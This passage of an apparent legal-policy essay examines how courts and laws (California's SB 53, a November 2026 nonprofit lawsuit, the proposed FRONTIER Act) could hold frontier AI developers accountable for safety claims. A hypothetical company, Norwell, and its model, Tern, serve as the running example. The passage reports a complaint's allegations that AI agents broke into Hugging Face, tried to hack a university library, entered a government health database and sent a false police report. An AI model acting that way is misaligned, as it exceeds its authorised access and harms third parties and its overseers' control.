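That would give Norwell something to challenge in court. An outsider would have a harder time, because EU law generally requires people who contest a decision addressed to somebody else to show that it affects them directly and individually, which is hard to show for a risk that everyone shares. Outsiders may also have less information, because the European rules require disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires publication, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model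 Disclosure Law* (2025).

The White House Accord is voluntary, so outsiders cannot enforce six companies' promise to hire auditors under it. But California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announced that an auditor had approved its biological tests when no auditor had looked at them, the state attorney general could sue. A company that made an honest and reasonable mistake would have a defense.

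### The November lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they are suing under California's unfair competition law and say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) adds that they call this a public nuisance.

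The nonprofits also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms the models could cause. They probably make this claim to establish standing, since a group that merely disapproves of a company has no injury for a court to remedy.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it says OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That estimate is about AI in general, so a judge could learn little from it about any one model.

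The complaint alleges that the companies don't fully understand their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. This sounds like a criticism of their safety cases, but the suit challenges the outcome: it treats these failings as a reason to stop the work, not to redo the assessment. Finding or filling gaps in a company's documents would therefore not be enough to decide the case. The judge would have to form a view of how dangerous frontier models are, which procedural review is supposed to avoid.

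Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Such an order would leave the judgment about risk to the overseer. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." In October, eight more states sued OpenAI and asked for a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that reliably, so the condition might amount to a complete ban.

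### What a procedural claim would look like

A procedural complaint against Norwell would be much narrower. The plaintiff might allege that Norwell promised in its framework to run a trial on the version for sale, but tested a version from six weeks earlier and didn't mention this in the published summary. The plaintiff would ask the court to make Norwell rerun the trial or justify the old one, and perhaps to suspend sales in the meantime.

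California's attorney general could bring most of that claim today, but would be seeking a penalty. It is less clear whether a nonprofit could sue. Under SB 53, only the attorney general may sue to recover the penalty, but the act doesn't specify who may seek an order. It also does not limit remedies under existing law. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a nonprofit could argue that violating SB 53 is one and seek an order but no money. Norwell would reply that the legislature chose a single enforcer and that a private suit would get around that choice. The nonprofit would also have to show an injury of its own, and might again have to rely on its diversion of resources.

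If Tern contributed to an attack, the victims could sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal weight in such cases, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not only what was usual. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Even if Norwell's rivals all gave novices a single day with their models too, a jury could still decide that a longer trial would have cost little and that Norwell should have run one. The biologist's memo would be the victims' best evidence.

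This might give Norwell a reason to take the memo seriously before release. But the victims would have to prove that Tern helped the attacker, and the company might be unable to pay them. The November complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nuclear power has a similar gap, because American law caps an operator's liability at the available insurance and an accident could cause far more damage than that.

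### What Congress might change

In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. The table compares SB 53 with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
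|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether precautions are adequate | The company | For the largest developers, a reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Standard | The company's own framework | Expected benefits must outweigh the catastrophic risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |
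| Court orders to comply | Not mentioned, except for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Who can sue the developer | California's attorney general, and whistleblowers over retaliation | The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

The largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Their reviewers would report at least every six months. A company that ignored a reviewer for 60 days could owe $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the listed violations are mostly procedural, such as refusing access or failing to respond to a report. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a company must fix what the reviewer found.

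The reviewers would have some reason to be strict, because the department could revoke their license if models they approved turned out to be inadequately protected. They would have little reason to fear lawsuits from the public, since the bill makes them immune from suits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct.

Courts would be involved mainly when the government stops a model. The Commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to give reasons in writing. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court, which could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The bill would therefore bring NEPA's standard of review into AI law, but for the companies' benefit. A critic who thought the secretary should have stopped Tern, or that a reviewer had been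 too lenient, would have no equivalent right. Critics who could show standing might be able to use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the department's rules or its decision to license a weak reviewer.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. By its own terms, SB 53 yields to federal law, so much of it would probably lapse. But states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. The November lawsuit rests on an ordinary business law, so it might survive even if the bill ended California's requirement that developers publish risk assessments.

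None of this is law yet. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covers a June House proposal that would have temporarily overridden state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

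The federal government has also tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every such attempt since December 2025. Democrats won control of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

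### Secrecy

Norwell would resist showing its full safety case to a plaintiff, partly for good reasons. An attacker would learn from its biologists' notes which approaches came closest to getting dangerous instructions out of Tern. A description of the content filters could help someone get around them. Other pages would interest only competitors.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the complete version for five years, so a court would have something to read. But a plaintiff has to know about a fault to sue over it, and suing may be the only way to learn about it. The summaries of risks from internal use are even harder to get, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

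Many procedural faults would be safe to publish, though. Knowing that Norwell tested an older version of Tern, put 30 novices in each group and never answered a memo would not help anyone make a pathogen. A law could require a public argument that includes such facts, with the laboratory details in a sealed annex. The FRONTIER Act would allow a confidential annex of this kind in its reviewers' reports. It would also let attorneys general, but not the public, ask the Commerce Department to check whether a company had redacted too much. The department could read the full report in private and would have 30 days to decide.

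In a lawsuit, the judge could read the sealed annex privately, which would be enough to find out whether Norwell had answered the memo. This would work badly for technical questions, because nobody would be there to argue against the company, and a judge might not notice that 30 novices are too few.

The court could instead let an independent biologist read everything on the plaintiff's behalf, under an order not to reveal the dangerous parts. The FRONTIER Act has similar rules for the auditors who would check whether companies follow their frameworks. They would see unredacted material, but a company could make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The biologist could tell the judge that the trial was too small without telling the plaintiff what the novices had tried to make. The plaintiff would have to trust an expert who couldn't explain everything, and it might be hard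 to find one with no ties to the industry. But a court order would protect the expert's access even if the expert harshly criticized Norwell.
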